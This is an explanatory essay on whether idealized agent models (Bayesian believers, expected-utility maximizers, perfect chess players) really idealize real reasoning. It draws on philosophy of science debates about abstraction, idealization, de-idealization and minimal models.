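# Tests for whether an idealized agent model really idealizes the reasoning it targets

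## What an idealized agent is meant to be an ideal of

An idealized agent is a formal description of a reasoner that is perfect in some way that every real reasoner is not. It may never contradict itself, never overlook a consequence of what it believes, or never pick the worse of two options. Philosophers use such agents to study what rational belief requires, economists use them to predict what people will buy and sell, and AI researchers use them to work out what a very capable machine might do. In all three fields, a model of flawless reasoning might isolate what matters in real reasoning, as a frictionless plane isolates what matters about a sliding block, or it might describe something else that happens to reach the right answers.

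An *agent model* is any formal description of something that forms beliefs and chooses actions. Its *target* is the real reasoner, or capacity for reasoning, that people hope to learn about from the model.

### Three ideal reasoners

The first ideal concerns strength of belief. A person can be nearly sure that it will rain and only mildly confident that the train will be late. Philosophers call these strengths *credences* and write them as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most Bayesians (philosophers who study belief this way) accept. The first is that credences must behave like probabilities. None can be negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that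 make it true. One argument for this rule is that someone who breaks it can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and collects $100 either way.

The second rule, *conditionalization*, governs learning. When evidence arrives, the believer sets her credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Her new credence in X after learning E is Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), where Cr stands for her old credences. Suppose an astronomer in 1919 gives credence 0.1 to general relativity, which entails that the Sun bends starlight, 0.1 to the possibility that the theory is false but starlight bends anyway, and 0.8 to no bending.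 Observations during an eclipse then show bending. Her credence in no bending falls to zero, the other two credences are multiplied by five, and her credence in relativity rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If she had already expected bending, with credences of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the same observation would have raised her credence in relativity only to 0.125.

The credences she held before the evidence are her *prior*, and the two rules barely constrain it. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one believer may become more confident that the next raven will be black and another less confident, and both may have conditionalized correctly from priors that obey the probability rules. A complete model of an ideal learner therefore must also specify a prior. The most ambitious candidate is the universal prior, which spreads probability over the outputs of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more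 weight.

Deduction has its own ideal, *logical omniscience*, which means believing with certainty every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. The probability rules require at least part of this. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, so a logical truth gets credence 1 however long its proof. Real reasoners fall far short of this ideal. In 1915, Einstein derived from his new theory an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly grew more confident in the theory, without any new observation, because he had learned that it entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known about the entailment without deriving it.

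The third ideal is a chooser who takes the act with the highest expected utility. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

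| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes rank as before, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. Utilities must therefore record how strong a preference is. Many theorists derive them from representation theorems, which are proofs that any preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximizing some expected utility.

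### Ideals that no machine can compute

A function takes an input and returns an output, as addition takes two numbers and returns their sum. It is *computable* if some finite list of instructions, followed mechanically, gives the correct output for every input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable. The standard example of a function that isn't computable goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. This function takes a program as its input and returns whether that program will eventually stop, and no program can give the correct answer for every input. The number of steps must be finite but has no upper limit, so a function can be computable even if calculating its output would take billions of years.

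A machine could match some idealized agents exactly, but not others. An ideal agent choosing between two acts, given two possible states of the weather, needs only a little arithmetic. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no machine could implement it exactly. Dovetail, a research group in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), treats the best computable agent and the best agent that must finish in a reasonable time as separate ideals in its wiki page *Ideal agent*, and concludes that there will be no single ideal agent. It also raises the possibility that no computable agent comes closest to an uncomputable one, just as no fraction is the largest one below pi. In that case, "as near to the ideal as a machine can get" would not describe any machine.

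### Three jobs for one model

A written description of a choice's acts, outcomes and probabilities can help the chooser decide. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that it can also help a third party predict what the chooser will do. The same agent model can describe or explain how real reasoners behave, set a standard for them, or guide the building of a machine.

Psychologists who study judgment draw a similar division. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, distinguishes normative models, which are standards for evaluation, descriptive models, which explain what people do, and prescriptive models, which are designs for improvement. He likens prescriptive models to engineering. His examples are mostly aids for people, such as making a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan for new employees, but a program that draws conclusions from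 data is also a design. Scientists increasingly use software that simulates an ideal Bayesian believer to get from data to hypothesis, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program that copied the limits of human thinkers would defeat the purpose.

A false prediction counts against a model offered as a description, but not necessarily against one offered as a standard, because people who depart from the standard may be choosing badly. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, gives this reply to critics who treat well-known violations of the theory as refuting it as a norm. The reply is a good one, but anyone who relies on it is no longer offering the model as a description of those people. Baron warns against the opposite mistake, in which theorists assume that people are rational, infer the standard from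 people's behaviour, and then conclude that people are rational and that nobody needs help.

A standard for judging a choice may be a bad rule for making one. According to *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, a rule that guides an agent has to rely on what she believes, while a judgment of what she ought to have done may rest on facts she did not know. Baron adds that calculation takes time. A person who computed every expected utility before acting could lose more from the delay than she gained from the better choice.

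### A chess player modelled by perfect play

Chess shows that an idealized agent can do one of these jobs without doing another. The game has no chance or hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. A perfect player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The rules alone determine the result of each position, so a logically omniscient player would know the result of the game before the first move. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) imagined two such players, who look at the pieces for a moment before either one resigns or they agree to a draw.

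Perfect play works well as a standard wherever it can be computed. Programmers have solved all chess positions with up to six or seven pieces by working backward from finished games, and stored the results in files called tablebases. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used the six-piece tablebase to grade 24.6 million moves by amateurs and 880,000 from top tournaments, counting a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force. The position had the strongest influence on error, in particular the share of legal moves that were blunders. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when nine in ten legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when three in ten were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Perfect play defined the errors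 in this study, but it could not have predicted any of these findings, because a perfect player plays every position equally well.

Whether even perfect play is the right standard depends on the player's goal. Two moves that both hold a draw count as equal under perfect play, though one may set the opponent a much harder problem. A person who wants to beat another person should prefer the harder one, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

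Perfect play is a much worse description of how people play. Nobody can compute it for a full board, so the nearest stand-in is a chess engine far stronger than any human. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how often engines chose the move that a human player had made. Fifteen versions of the engine Stockfish, each looking a different number of moves ahead, matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. That is much better than chance, since a typical position offers about thirty legal moves, and it suggests that trying to win gives engines and people a good deal in common. But the strongest versions were the best predictors even of weak players, so weakening the engine did not make its play more human. Maia, a neural network that the same researchers trained on human games, matched over 52 percent. *Chessformer* (Monroe,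 Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the figure to 57.1 percent, on a test where the original Maia scores 51.6. It also used the same network design to strengthen a leading engine, but for that purpose the network was trained on the engine's games against itself instead of human games.

The mismatch appears in game results as well as in moves. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as dead even and compared the results of human games from them with what the players' ratings would predict. Some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points, and they tended to favour the same side across separate sets of player accounts. The effect is small, and Park leaves open whether the positions cause it or whether players who choose a line know it unusually well. The engine's "even" is close enough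 for a rough forecast, but it doesn't fully capture what makes a position hard for a person.

Shannon used perfect play as a guide to building a chess machine, but the machine could not carry out the full calculation. From the opening, it would cover about 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play, and a computer checking one per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. So he kept the pattern of the calculation, in which each side picks its best move given the other side's best reply, but stopped it after a few moves and estimated the value of the resulting position using rules of thumb, such as counting a queen as 9 pawns and a rook as 5. A program of this general kind beat a reigning world champion in 1997. The estimate, however, has no counterpart in the perfect player. Exact evaluation has only three values (win, draw and loss), so to a player who never errs,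 the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move, and the difference between an "easy win" and a "difficult win" matters only to players who can make mistakes.

### The same answers by different routes

Shannon described a second machine that would play perfectly without calculating anything. It would look up each move in a dictionary that gave the correct move for every possible position, roughly 10<sup>43</sup> in all. Both machines would play the same moves in every game, but only the first would do anything that looks like reasoning about the future. Tablebases are real dictionaries of this sort for endings with few pieces. A six-piece table has no entries for positions with seven pieces, while a program that searches can still look ahead from them.

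Most standards for reasoning specify only the correct answers. Baron notes that one could define correct subtraction by its digit-by-digit steps, but that most normative models in his field specify no procedure. Dovetail draws the same distinction among AI models. An agent may behave as though it maximized utility, or it may contain an algorithm that maximizes utility by construction. The group uses "utility maximizer" to mean the second kind.

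A close match in answers is weak evidence of a shared process, even when the target is a person. Chess players do look ahead along particular lines, as Shannon remarked. But when McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia, a model that predicts human moves, look ahead, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The version without lookahead predicted human moves better, even though it left out something people do. "The same answers" can also mean several things. For example, an engine weakened until it wins as often as a club player matches that player's results but chooses different moves.

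Calling a model an idealization of reasoning therefore leaves open which capacity it idealizes, whose capacity it is, and for what purpose. If the Bayesian believer is said to idealize scientific thought, the capacity might be that of the 1919 astronomers, who responded to a new observation, or that of Einstein in 1915, who worked out what a theory implied. A model can represent the first perfectly and be unable to represent the second. The reasoner might be one scientist, a whole research community, or a computer with more memory than any scientist has. The economist Herbert Simon specified the reasoner explicitly in 1955, when he called for a model of choice that fits the information and computing power organisms actually possess, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The purpose might be any of the three jobs. A defender who changes the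 purpose to suit each objection, treating the model as a standard when its predictions fail and as a prediction when nobody can meet the standard, makes it impossible to test.

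## Leaving out and falsifying: abstraction and idealization

A complete description of a reasoner would be as hard to study as the reasoner, so every agent model differs from its target. Many philosophers of science call it *abstraction* when the modeller omits a feature of the target, and *idealization* when the modeller deliberately describes the target as having a feature it lacks. On this usage, an abstract description is true but partial, while an idealized one is false in some respect that the modeller knows about. An economist who describes a shopper's budget and tastes but not her height has abstracted. If he adds that she knows every price in the city, he has idealized. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, credit the distinction to several authors, including Nancy Cartwright in 1989, Martin Jones in 2005 and Peter Godfrey-Smith in 2009.

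Mäki (2019) explains in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* that scientists drop an error or a failed hypothesis when they learn it is false, but they know from the start that an idealization is false and keep it for a purpose. Mäki reserves the word "idealization" for assumptions that push some quantity to an extreme, such as zero friction or an infinite population. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) counts any intentional distortion, which would include giving a modeled agent a memory only ten times too large. John Norton uses a separate term, *approximation*, for an inexact description of the target itself that doesn't introduce a second, imaginary system.

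### Silence about a limit

The distinction is harder to apply than to state. A block sliding down a slope accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration of free fall (9.8 metres per second squared), θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures the friction. For a slope of 30 degrees, a physicist who sets μ to zero gets 4.9 metres per second squared, a precise answer that is exactly true of no real slope. If she says nothing about μ, she can conclude only that the acceleration is at most 4.9, because friction slows the block. This conclusion is weaker, but it is true of every such slope. The frictionless plane is therefore an idealization, even though people often describe it as "leaving friction out". Leaving a term out of an equation has the same effect as setting it to zero.

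A map without contour lines looks like a clear case of abstraction. It leaves out heights, but nobody concludes that the land is flat, and it still shows correctly which towns the roads join. But a walker might use the map to estimate that a 10-kilometre path will take her two hours at 5 kilometres per hour. If the path climbs 600 metres, a common rule of thumb adds another hour. Her estimate depended on the ground being flat, though neither she nor the mapmaker claimed that it was.

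The philosopher Onora O'Neill proposed a criterion that fits the walker's mistake. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), she counts reasoning as abstract if its conclusions do not depend on whether the things in question have the omitted feature, and as idealizing if its conclusions hold only when those things have some particular feature. By this criterion, the map supports abstract reasoning about roads and idealizing reasoning about walking times, so the distinction applies more often to uses of a model than to models themselves.

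The same criterion settles the case of an agent "without" memory limits. Leaving memory limits out of a model amounts to assuming there are none when the conclusion would fail for an agent that had them. Formal descriptions of an ideal believer rarely mention memory, and some conclusions drawn from them hold however much the agent can remember. For example, anyone who pays $75 and $30 for two bets that together return $100 loses $5. Other conclusions depend on a memory that no physical reasoner could have. If an agent has opinions on 300 unrelated yes-or-no questions, the probability rules require a credence in each of the 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of answers. That is about 10<sup>90</sup> credences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Unless the credences follow a pattern simple enough to store in short form, a modeller who concludes that this agent will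 respond correctly to any evidence about any combination has assumed such a memory.

### False powers under the name of abstraction

O'Neill objected to theories of justice and rational choice whose defenders describe them as abstract. In 1987 she complained, in a passage Mäki quotes, that in idealization "much (too much) that is false of human agents is added". She specified the additions in a 1989 paper, where she argued that accounts of rational choice assume levels of information, coherence and calculating ability that no human being has. She calls this idealization masquerading as abstraction. Such a theory appears to cover everyone because it seems only to omit details, but it fits some people better than others, and those it fits badly then look defective.

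O'Neill's main example is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life. Besides leaving out this knowledge, Rawls added an assumption. To give these people a reason to care about later generations, he suggested thinking of them as heads of families. This assumes a form of family in which one member can justly speak for the rest. O'Neill objects that it hides the question of justice between men and women instead of answering it.

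Charles Mills adopted the distinction, crediting O'Neill, in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*. He accepted that all theorizing involves abstraction, but objected that ideal theorists treat actual people and societies as mere deviations from the ideal, which need no theory of their own. In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, McKenna and Dunne list four idealizations that Mills thought have this effect, including ignoring or downplaying the limits of human cognition. They extend the criticism to the study of knowledge, arguing that a theorist who builds perfect reasoners into the theory will lack the concepts to explain what follows from being an imperfect one.

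Mills's complaint has force against a theorist who stops at the ideal, but less against one who uses the ideal to find what needs explaining. Mäki calls this second approach the benchmark use of a model and finds it in Max Weber, who proposed comparing real conduct with perfectly rational conduct to identify the emotions and errors behind the difference. The study of chess blunders similarly used perfect play to identify errors, then explained them with data about positions and players. Because the ideal player lacks the factors that explained the errors, the researchers had to theorize about those factors separately, as Mills would have wished.

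Mäki also rejects O'Neill's view that an idealization is a false claim about the world. An economist who assumes a closed economy may mean that trade is too small to matter for her question, or that she will add it later. She isn't asserting that the country has no foreign trade. This fairly describes what modellers intend, but it doesn't undermine O'Neill's criterion, because a conclusion can depend on a feature whatever the modeller meant by assuming it. O'Neill does go too far in holding that idealizing reasoning does not apply where the assumed feature is missing. On an icy slope with μ at 0.02, the block accelerates at 4.7 metres per second squared, and the frictionless answer of 4.9 is close enough for many purposes.

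### Friedman's defence and Musgrave's reply

Economists have famously disagreed about how much falsity is acceptable in a theory. In 1953 Milton Friedman answered critics who had found that business firms do not try to maximize their expected returns. He held that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", and that the only test of an assumption is whether the theory containing it predicts well. As Caamaño Alegre (2020) recounts in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, Friedman supported this with an imaginary theory of the wheat market that was realistic in every detail. It would have to include each trader's eye colour and family size, and it would be useless.

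Friedman's wheat example proves that economists must leave things out, but not that they must say anything false. A theory that omits traders' eye colour makes no false claim about their eyes. Assuming that a firm maximizes returns perfectly is different, because it makes a claim about the firm that can be false. Mäki similarly criticizes Friedman for confusing telling nothing but the truth with telling the whole truth.

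Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traced Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. Galileo's law of falling bodies, which Friedman had used as an analogy, can illustrate all three. The law ignores air. Someone who applies it to a cannonball makes a *negligibility assumption*, that air has too little effect to matter. This is usually true for a cannonball but false for a feather. Someone who restricts the law to bodies falling in a vacuum makes a *domain assumption*, which specifies where the theory applies. A teacher who ignores air in the first lesson and introduces it later makes a *heuristic assumption*, which simplifies the reasoning at an early stage.

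A negligibility assumption can be true even though the sentence "there is no air" is false. A domain assumption protects the theory from counterexamples, but Musgrave argued that the more unrealistic the assumption is, the less testable the theory becomes. A theory that applied only to perfectly informed buyers could neither fail nor succeed in a world without any. Whether Friedman overlooked all this is open to dispute. Mäki finds in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that the 1953 essay mixes inconsistent ingredients that could support several positions. One is that Friedman was making negligibility claims all along, since he wrote that a theory asserts which forces are important and which are not.

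### What justifies an idealization

Philosophers of science reached a related classification by asking when a scientist should remove a false assumption. Weisberg distinguishes Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each has its own justification.

In Galilean idealization, which Ernan McMullin described in 1985, a scientist simplifies a problem to make it solvable and corrects the simplifications later. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) reviews one of McMullin's cases, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as motionless and ignored relativity, although the electron in a low orbit moves at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity to the model, and his version agreed with Bohr's for slow electrons and also accounted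 for a fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. McMullin took this kind of success as a reason to trust the original model, because correcting its false assumptions improved its results without overturning them. The philosopher Robert Batterman sees a paradox in justifying an idealization by the prospect of removing it.

A minimalist idealization is permanent. The modeller keeps only the few factors that produce the behaviour of interest, and holds that further detail would not improve the explanation. The modeller justifies this by arguing that the missing details make no difference. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models of one target because no single model is at once accurate, general and simple. Friedman, for example, wrote that an economist may treat the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and as a monopolist for another. Each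 model has to be useful for its own problem.

### Unlimited computing time

Many agent models assume that the agent has as much computing time as it needs. This is false of every real reasoner, and the defence a modeller must give depends on what kind of assumption it is. Musgrave's heuristic assumptions and McMullin's Galilean idealizations overlap enough to be grouped together.

| Kind of assumption | What the modeller claims | Evidence the modeller owes |
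|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Time runs short, but this hardly changes the result | A calculation or measurement of how much the result changes |
| Domain | The model covers only tasks that the reasoner can finish | A way to recognize such tasks, and real examples of them |
| Heuristic or Galilean | The assumption is a first step | A later version with limited time that does at least as well |
| Minimalist | Time limits have no bearing on the behaviour in question | An argument that they make no difference |
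| Multiple-models | The model answers one question, and other models answer others | A statement of which question, and a record of success on it |

Games illustrate three ways to justify assuming that an agent has unlimited time. Noughts and crosses has at most 362,880 sequences of moves, so time limits are negligible for a computer that plays it. Chess endings with six pieces are a domain in which an agent can play as if its time were unlimited, because tablebases cover them completely. Neither of the first two justifications works for the opening position of chess, where the full calculation is out of reach. Shannon treated perfect play from that position as a first step, which then needed a version with limited time, and he supplied one.

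A modeller who moves from one row to another has something new to justify. Suppose an economist first calls investors' time limits negligible, then sees data showing that hurried investors choose differently. She can now claim that her model covers only unhurried investors. But she then needs a way to identify them other than checking whether they fit the model, and she can no longer apply the model to hurried ones.

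### The relaxation test

Several of these obligations call for the same check, which is to make the false assumption a little truer and see whether the conclusion still holds. *Relaxation test* is a working label for this check, as are the names of the other tests below, and the arguments behind them belong to the philosophers cited. John Earman stated the principle for physics in 2004, writing that an effect was never genuine if it vanishes when the idealizations are removed. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would barely change the predicted value. Even Friedman described something close to this check. He wrote that to learn why they may ignore the colour of a businessman's eyes but not the size of his costs, economists have to compare how far predictions miss when they take each factor into account.

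Suppose a model assumes that buyers know every price. An item costs shops $10 to supply and is worth $20 to each buyer, and every buyer wants one. The shops' prices are fixed and spread evenly between $10 and $20. A buyer who knows them all pays close to $10. If she checks only k shops chosen at random, the lowest price she finds averages 10 + 10/(k + 1) dollars, which is $10.10 for 99 shops, $11 for nine and $12 for four. The price she pays rises gradually as her knowledge shrinks, so the conclusion that she pays near the minimum passes the test for small departures from perfect knowledge.

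If the shops set their own prices and buyers know every price, any shop charging more than $10 loses its customers to a rival that charges slightly less, so competition drives the price down to $10. The assumption is relaxed slightly if a buyer can enter her first shop for free but pays one cent for each further visit. If all shops then charge $12, one of them can raise its price by half a cent without losing customers, because a customer who left would spend a cent to save half a cent. The same reasoning applies at every price below $20, so $20 is the only stable price. The economist Peter Diamond published this argument in 1971. A cost of one cent moves the price from one end of the range to the other, so the conclusion fails the test.

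Another way to make the model a little truer is to suppose that nine buyers in ten know every price and the tenth buys at whichever shop she happens to enter. Hal Varian analysed markets of this type in 1980. A shop can always give up on the informed buyers, charge $20 and earn $10 from each uninformed customer. Competition for the informed buyers holds its average profit down to what it would earn this way. With one buyer in ten uninformed, the shops together earn an average of $1 per buyer, so the average price paid is $11. The conclusion that competition keeps prices near cost therefore still holds when a tenth of the buyers are uninformed, but it fails when every buyer faces a one-cent cost.

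The example shows that an assumption passes or fails the test only relative to a conclusion and a particular way of relaxing the assumption. Someone who says that perfect knowledge is "only a simplification" has to say which result she wants to keep and how real buyers' knowledge falls short. The same questions arise for theorems in AI alignment that derive power-seeking from perfect optimization.

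### Why the limits are hard to put back

The buyers also illustrate an objection to the test. To take away their perfect knowledge, the modeller had to specify what a visit costs, what buyers expect to find in the next shop, and which of them stay ignorant. None of this was in the original model, where buyers had no need to search. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that de-idealization, replacing a false assumption with a truer one, seldom reverses an earlier step. Scientists often start from a simple model, perhaps one borrowed from another field, so there is no earlier, more detailed version to go back to.

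Knuuttila and Morgan's clearest case is the "economic man" of the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 gave this agent perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight of the future to work out what complete rationality would involve. Correcting the model would mean adding ignorance, and Knight distinguished two kinds: *risk*, which a probability distribution can describe, and genuine *uncertainty*, which it cannot. Adding only risk would leave out the uncertainty. Knight later added that his perfectly informed man had no intelligence or power of reasoning and amounted to a slot machine, since someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. A modeller who wanted to make him realistic would have to add reasoning, which they describe as a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

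Shannon faced a small version of this difficulty because his chess machine had to estimate the value of positions, which a perfect player does not need to do. Whether a conclusion about perfect play still holds when time is limited therefore depends partly on how good those estimates are.

Making a model's assumptions truer can introduce new falsehoods. Health economists have made the abstract idea of utility measurable with the quality-adjusted life year, which weights a year of life from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The scale lets them compare a hip replacement with kidney dialysis, but it also treats every step from 0 to 1 as equally large, which Knuuttila and Morgan find doubtful, especially near the two ends. Modellers also cannot always correct one assumption at a time. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) argues against the common belief that a model divides into accurate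 parts that account for its success and inaccurate parts that distort only what is irrelevant. If the mathematics cannot produce an answer without the false assumptions, removing one of them may leave no model to test.

### Closeness to a more realistic model

Luo and Chua accept much of this but defend a weaker form of de-idealization. In their view, the critics have attacked an extreme version, in which the scientist must return from the model to a complete representation of the world. Nobody has such a representation, so no model could be justified by that standard. They ask instead whether the idealized model is close, in the respects that matter for the purpose, to another model that scientists have reason to think is more realistic. The second model may contain idealizations of its own, as Sommerfeld's model of the atom did in giving the nucleus no internal structure.

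For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas (n is the amount of gas and R a constant) on the false assumptions that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation, (P + an<sup>2</sup>/V<sup>2</sup>)(V − nb) = nRT, corrects both assumptions, with a accounting for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. Setting a and b to zero gives back the ideal law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel, the pressures from the two equations differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre vessel, the ideal law gives a pressure about 25 percent higher than the van der Waals equation does. The comparison shows where the ideal law is safe to use, even though the van der Waals equation still treats molecules as hard, featureless balls.

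Models cannot always be linked by adjustable quantities the way these two are, and some families of linked models break down in the limit. Luo and Chua give the example of the cosmological constant, which governs the curvature of empty space. When physicists shrink it towards zero, the energy does not settle smoothly to its value in flat space. The one-cent search cost behaves in the same way, since the price stays at $20 however small the cost becomes and drops to $10 only when the cost is exactly zero. For such cases, Luo and Chua allow looser comparisons. Early models of black holes, for example, assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption produced the models' singularities, where gravity becomes infinite. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, using different mathematics and a somewhat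 different definition of a singularity. Luo and Chua also accept a long record of refinements that each bring a model's predictions closer to measurements.

Their reply means that the relaxation test doesn't need a complete description. But the test then depends on knowing which of two models is more realistic, and they say that this takes prior theoretical reasons, which vary with the purpose. Their examples come from physics, where a theory of matter had already established that molecules have size. Theories of reasoning provide less guidance. In chess, for example, McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the strongest versions of Stockfish best predicted even weak players' moves. Engines that look fewer moves ahead seem more realistic, because people cannot look far ahead, but by this measure they were less like human players.

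## Minimal models and the proof that details do not matter

A model can explain its target without being close to a realistic description of it. Physicists study how liquids flow using a model that is wrong about nearly everything molecules do, and they don't plan to correct it. Philosophers call this kind of model a *minimal model*. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that such models explain because of a separate argument that the details in which real systems differ do not affect their large-scale behaviour, and not because the models share features with those systems.

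### A fluid made of particles on a grid

Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas automaton. Identical particles sit on a flat grid in which every point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one step in the direction it is facing. When particles meet, they change direction by a fixed rule that preserves their number and total momentum. Real molecules move in three dimensions at many speeds, and they attract and repel one another at a distance. Yet when averaged over many grid points, the particles' flow through a pipe matches that of a slow liquid. It is fastest in the middle, and its speed falls off towards the walls along a parabola.

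To explain the match, Batterman and Rice consider a large space of possible systems that includes both real fluids and the lattice gas. They apply a transformation, devised by the physicist Leo Kadanoff, that replaces each small block of a system with its average, producing a coarser system with the same large-scale behaviour. Repeating this removes more and more detail. Systems that start out very different but end at the same point form a *universality class*, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite perhaps drastic physical differences. The details that the averaging removes cannot affect the flow. The features that remain are locality (particles affect only their neighbours), conservation and symmetry. The lattice gas has all of these, so it belongs to the class.

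Games of chance give a simple example of how repeated averaging can prove that details are irrelevant. Suppose we subtract the average payoff from any game with a numerical payoff, then replace the game with one that pays the sum of two plays divided by √2. The standard deviation of the payoffs stays the same, but their skewness (lopsidedness) shrinks by a factor of √2. After ten rounds, each payoff combines 1,024 plays and the skewness is 1/32 of what it was. All games with the same finite standard deviation approach the same bell curve, so a coin toss can stand in for a die in questions about long-run totals. The proof also identifies the exceptions, which are games where huge payoffs are common enough to make the standard deviation infinite. Their totals do not approach a bell curve, so a coin toss is a poor stand-in for them.

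The number of neighbours each grid point has is one detail of the fluid model that does matter. On a square grid, where particles can move in four directions instead of six, the flow depends on how the pipe lies relative to the grid lines. Water has no such preferred directions.

### Fisher's sex ratio

Batterman and Rice's second case is the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Every animal in the next generation has one father and one mother, so the males as a group have exactly as many offspring as the females. Suppose 100 males and 300 females have 600 offspring. The average male has six and the average female has two, so a parent of four sons can expect 24 grandchildren, while a parent of four daughters can expect eight. An inherited tendency to produce sons will therefore spread until males are no longer the rarer sex.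 When females are rarer, a tendency to produce daughters will spread for the same reason.

Fisher's model treats the population as infinitely large and omits the animals' bodies, food and enemies. The argument holds whatever these are like, and even when a few males do most of the mating, because it depends only on the average number of offspring per male. The relative resources needed to raise sons and daughters do matter. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, the population settles at two daughters for every son, because parents then devote equal amounts of food to each sex.

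The pattern of mating also matters. In some wasps, the young mate with one another where they hatch, so brothers compete for the same females and extra sons are wasted. William Hamilton showed in 1967 that if n unrelated mothers lay their eggs in each place, the stable share of sons is (n − 1)/2n, or 25 percent for two mothers and 45 percent for ten. Fisher's assumption that animals mate at random across the whole population therefore matters to his result, but it passes the relaxation test because the share approaches one half as n grows.

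### Where the explanation comes from

Michael Strevens defends a simpler account. In his view, an explanation should cite only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. An idealized model explains because its true parts describe those factors, while its false parts distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target", a phrase that *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes. The false assumption can also be informative. For example, a physicist may derive the law relating a gas's pressure and volume by assuming that its molecules never collide, which signals that collisions do not affect the law.

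This account assumes that a model can be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts, which Rice denies. Everything the lattice gas specifies about where particles are and how fast they move is false of water. Fisher's assumption of an infinite population removes chance from every step of his calculation, so its effect is not confined to one part of the model. Rice calls such models holistically distorted. He holds that scientists may use them because the distortions make powerful mathematical techniques available, and he suggests universality classes as the link between model and target. If he is right, a modeller has to show that the model as a whole belongs to the same universality class as its target.

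Marc Lange raises three objections to Batterman and Rice in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). First, if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, but scientists never explain a simple model by a messy real system. Second, membership in the class looks like another common feature, so the account may be one of the common-features accounts it was supposed to replace. Third, Batterman and Rice require an explanation to show why such different systems share features like symmetry, but Lange replies that an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by its symmetry can be complete without explaining the symmetry itself.

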